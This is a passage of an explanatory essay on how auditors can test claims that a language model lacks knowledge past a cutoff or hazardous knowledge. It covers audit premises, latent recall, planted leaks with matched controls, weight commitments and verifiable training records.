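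Two of Anthropic's models show how refusal can differ from ignorance. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, they share weights, but Fable 5, the version for general release, has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5 declines a biology question that Mythos 5 answers, the reason cannot be a gap in its training.

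MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its recent models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. The safety of these models depends on controlling who can use them and what they will answer, so a test for missing knowledge would check a claim that Anthropic has not made about them.

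## What a clean audit result can establish

When a developer does claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, an auditor may test the claim and find nothing. To conclude from this that the model lacks the knowledge, the auditor needs five premises:

1. The boundary is clear enough to tell which information falls outside it.
2. The tests cover that information.
3. The model would reveal the information if it had it.
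4. The auditor compared the model's score with the right baseline.
5. The model that the auditor tested is the one people use.

If an auditor is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts about them are independent, the auditor should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

### Defining the boundary

Suppose talkie correctly names the date of a solar eclipse in 1936. Astronomers had calculated that date decades earlier, so the answer isn't a leak, even though the eclipse came after talkie's cutoff. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, handle such cases by dating claims instead of events. If $K(t)$ is everything publicly known at time $t$, the date of a claim $c$ is

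$$\tau(c)=\text{the earliest } t \text{ at which } c \text{ is in } K(t) \text{ or derivable from } K(t)$$

A claim counts as a leak if this date is later than the cutoff.

This definition works badly for mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anyone has proved it, so under this definition it is timeless and can never count as a leak. But a stray copy of Turing's 1936 paper in the training data would spoil a test of whether talkie can arrive at the same results by itself. "Derivable" is also vague, because it depends on who is deriving the result and how long they have.

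An auditor can avoid most of these problems by defining the boundary by document. "No text written after 1930" is clear whatever the text contains. The auditor can then ask only about facts that nobody could have derived, such as the names of later laws. For hazardous knowledge, the developer would have to publish its definition of "hazardous", and outside experts could sort a sample of borderline documents before the audit starts. If the experts often disagreed, a clean result would mean little for documents of that kind.

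### What the tests cover

Recall tests check for knowledge of facts, but text from after a model's cutoff can also give it later values. Luo and colleagues argue that removing explicit later facts from a modern model's responses does not make them safe for tuning a historical model. If Claude, whose ratings guided talkie's post-training, gave higher ratings to responses that treat women as men's equals, talkie could have acquired that preference without learning any facts from after 1930. A model that had passed every recall test would then mislead a historian who used it to study opinion in 1930.

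An auditor can partly test for this by comparing opinions before and after post-training. Suppose 40% of surviving editorials on women's suffrage from 1910 to 1913 support it. A base model with a 1913 cutoff writes supportive editorials 45% of the time, and its post-trained version does so 95% of the time. No single supportive editorial is an anachronism, since many people supported suffrage in 1913. But the jump shows that post-training moved the model's opinions away from those of the period. This test needs plenty of dated opinion on the same subject, and it will miss any attitude the auditor didn't think to check.

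The choice of factual questions can also leave gaps in an audit, as when Luo and colleagues asked about well-known events. An auditor could instead write questions from randomly chosen pages of later documents, plus extra pages from serials, reprints and other document types that filters tend to miss. A clean result would then apply to the whole collection the auditor sampled, but not to documents outside it.

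### Knowledge that a model does not state

*Inside-Out* gives the best-known evidence against the third premise. The researchers paired right and wrong answers to each question and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with a classifier that uses the model's internal states than with the best method based on token probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Llama.

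One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. But the classifier ranked both correct answers in the test above all four wrong ones. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who relied only on a model's answers or its token probabilities could therefore miss some of what it knows.

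Later research suggests that models still hold much of this knowledge but have trouble recalling it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had them supply the fact. The strongest models, including GPT-5, could do this for 95% to 98% of facts. They failed on 25% to 33% when asked about the same facts in other ways without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models held but could not recall directly.

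These models held almost as many obscure facts as well-known ones, but their recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A leaked fact is likely to be obscure to the model, so an audit could miss it. Historical models are much smaller, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

A small hint can bring out a fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token, while random first tokens made the models less accurate. But the hint also contains information. If an auditor asked talkie who won the 1936 presidential election and supplied "Franklin", talkie could easily finish the name even if its training data mentioned Roosevelt only as a governor. For comparison, the auditor would have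 to give the same hint to a model that cannot have learned the answer.

Further training can also improve recall. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, rewarded models for correct answers about one set of facts and found that the models got better at recalling other facts they previously couldn't retrieve. An auditor could train a historical model this way on facts from its own period, then ask it about later ones. The model should answer without writing out any reasoning, as in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), because otherwise it might work out a later fact that it had never read.

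An auditor can therefore best defend the third premise by trying several of these methods and reporting which ones found nothing. Anyone who can question a model can give it the opening of a later newspaper article or offer it a choice of answers. An auditor with access to the weights can also train a classifier on the model's internal states or check how quickly a suppressed skill returns with more training.

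### Planted leaks and matched controls

If all these methods find nothing, the auditor still needs to know how often they would have found a real leak. A model's recall of events from its own period probably gives too high an estimate of this rate. The auditor can measure it more directly by planting a leak, which means adding excluded facts to the training text of a test copy of the model, running the audit on that copy, and counting how many of those facts the audit finds.

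Suppose an auditor makes up 40 facts about the 1950s, such as a flood in an imaginary town, and puts each on one page of the test copy's training text. The audit finds 12 of them, so its sensitivity is 30%. The auditor then runs the same audit on the real model and finds nothing. If the real model had learned nine of the later facts that the audit covers, the chance of missing all nine would be $0.7^9$, or about 4%. If it had learned only one, the chance of missing it would be 70%. The clean result is therefore good evidence against nine or more leaked facts but very weak evidence against one.

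Forty facts are also too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Finding 12 of 40 is consistent with a true sensitivity from about 17% to 47%. At 17%, the auditor could rule out only leaks of 17 or more facts with the same confidence.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, planted leaks to study lookahead bias in models' forecasts of past events. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both copies, except that one copy's reports stated the outcomes and the other's omitted them. The second copy served as a matched control because its training text covered each subject just as much but didn't contain the answers.

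They scored forecasts by squared error, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On questions with no planted reports, the two copies did equally well. One report per question reduced the error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

A faint memory can greatly improve a forecast. Suppose a model without leaks would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by 75%, to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the error. A model that could not state the outcome if asked might therefore get most of the benefit of knowing it.

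The matched control matters because the usual comparison, between scores before and after the cutoff, can suggest a leak where there is none. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, relative to human forecasters. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge becomes less useful as events get further from its cutoff. If $m$ is a model's measured error on questions that might have leaked, $m_0$ the error it would have made without leaks, and $L$ the benefit of leakage, then

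$$m=m_0-L$$

The test measures only $m$, and more questions of the same kind won't separate the other two. A control provides an estimate of $m_0$, but a poor control gives a wrong one. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage when they compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, which they chose because its scores changed over time in a similar way. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

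Auditors also need to measure how often a test gives false alarms. Zhang, Chen and Stadie used a program to search the reasoning behind models' forecasts for claims from after a set date. On questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen, the program still attributed 0.2% to 0.6% of the reasoning to leaks, because the models sometimes made up events with later dates. An auditor who plants 40 facts should therefore also ask about 40 similar facts that were never planted.

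Zhang and Stadie note that a clean result limits how large a leak is likely to be but doesn't prove that there was none. They report the smallest effect that their test would probably have detected alongside each clean result, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. In their main comparison of leading models, this ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. Sixteen reports per question had an effect of only about 0.04 on the Qwen copy, so if the leading models learn in a similar way, the comparison could easily have missed a leak of that size.

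Planted leaks may also be easier to find than real ones. Zhang and Stadie added theirs in a short extra round of training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a model remembers a passage best just after training on it and that the memory then fades, so a leak from the middle of pretraining would probably be harder to detect. Planting leaks during pretraining is more realistic but takes far more computation. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed one such experiment, Hubble, which inserted test questions into a model's pretraining text. A single copy of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and sixteen copies raised it by about 21.

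### The audited model and the released one

A developer could pass an audit by submitting a different model from the one it releases. This is easy to prevent for open-weight models, because a program can compute a digest of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about training data that are tied to the released file's digest, so users can check that the statements apply to their copy.

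Outsiders can't compute a digest of weights that a company keeps private. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer first publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test text only after that. The developer then calculates the model's score on the text, such as how low a probability it assigns to a later newspaper, and supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that score. For a model of talkie's size, proving the main calculations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof covers a version of the weights rounded to whole numbers and does not reveal what text the model learned from. To know they are getting the same model, customers would also need proofs that the committed weights produced the answers they receive.

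A model can behave differently in use even when its weights are the ones that were audited. Ye tested models through a company that ran them at reduced numerical precision, and notes that the effect on their recall is unknown. A search tool can make a much larger difference. Zhang, Chen and Stadie let three models search the web for pages dated before a set day. On questions that the models could not have learned about in training, information from after that day still accounted for 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind their forecasts, because web pages often have wrong dates or later edits. An audit of the weights alone would not have detected this.

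### Open corpora and training records

An auditor who has the corpus can look for later text directly, and exact search works whether or not the model would reveal what it learned. But outsiders then have to trust that the developer really trained the model on the published corpus and nothing else. Choi and colleagues designed a way to check this from a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved during training. It has three main parts:

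1. The developer computes a number from the digests of all the training documents. That number determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so it is very hard to invent a false corpus that fits a finished model.
2. The auditor checks that each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the documents that came just before it in the order.
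3. The auditor repeats any suspicious stretch of training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The method can miss a modest amount of undeclared text added at a few points, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use in post-training. The auditor also needs access to the developer's confidential data and weights.

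Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, object that models may not always remember recent documents as the second check requires. In their scheme, a trusted auditor repeats the training run. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which normally makes the two sets of weights diverge, so the developer records certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. If the final weights still differ, the two sides can search their saved copies for the first step where the copies differ. The largest model they tested had 117 million weights, less than a hundredth of talkie's size, and the auditor has to pay for a second training run.

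*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer scheme that makes checking take much less computation. It records a short fingerprint of the data and the weights at every training step, and replays a few randomly chosen steps. A dishonest change would either alter a fingerprint or affect so many weights that a replay would probably expose it. On a model with 2 billion weights, the scheme slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. An outsider can use the record to check whether training included a particular passage. The practical version relies on a program that runs on the developer's own computers, and assumes that the developer cannot tamper with it.

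None of these schemes can show that a document is labelled correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A perfect training record for TypewriterLM would have proved that the model was trained on a certain volume of the House journal, but it would also have repeated the catalogue's date of 1789 for that volume, which is from the 1960s. Similarly, if a filter had wrongly passed a dangerous paper, the record would only confirm that the paper was in the approved data.

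A training record makes checking dates by hand more useful, because the auditor knows that nobody has swapped the documents. If people dated 3,000 randomly chosen documents and found none from after the cutoff, the auditor could be 95% confident that later documents make up no more than about 0.1% of the corpus. In a corpus of a million volumes, that could still be up to about 1,000 later volumes.

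### A scale of conclusions

What an auditor can reasonably conclude depends on how many of these checks were possible:

| Conclusion | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confirmed | A later document in the corpus with a verified date, or an answer with details that nobody could have guessed or inferred | The House journal volume; talkie's list of New Deal laws |
| Leak likely | A score clearly above a matched control, or a correct answer that would be an unlikely guess, with no source traced | GPT-5.5, whose advantage over earlier models' forecasts dropped sharply at its cutoff in Zhang and Stadie's tests |
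| No conclusion | No leak found, and no evidence that the test could have found one | TimeCapsule, which recalled almost nothing from before or after its cutoff |
| No leak found by a particular test | No leak found in a model that can recall similar permitted facts | The post-trained talkie under strict marking |
| No leak above a stated size | No leak found by a test whose sensitivity the auditor has measured with planted leaks, with a suitable control, broad coverage and proof that the audited model is the released one | The invented audit with 40 planted facts, if it met the other conditions |

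The last two rows are easy to confuse, but talkie's confirmed leak is a reminder that a result of "no leak found" depends on the test as much as on the model. To support the conclusion in the last row, the auditor has to state which version of the model they tested, what kinds of facts they asked about and how large a leak they could have missed. In the invented example, the auditor could accurately report that this version had probably learned fewer than 17 of the later facts in the test, provided that real leaks are as easy to find as planted ones.

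Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A historian studying everyday language in 1913 could probably accept a dozen leaked facts. Someone testing whether talkie can invent the helicopter would need to search the corpus for early writing about helicopters and check the date of every document they found. For a developer worried about biological weapons, a few leaked documents could matter more than thousands of harmless ones, so the developer should measure a leak by what it would let somebody do rather than by how many facts leaked.
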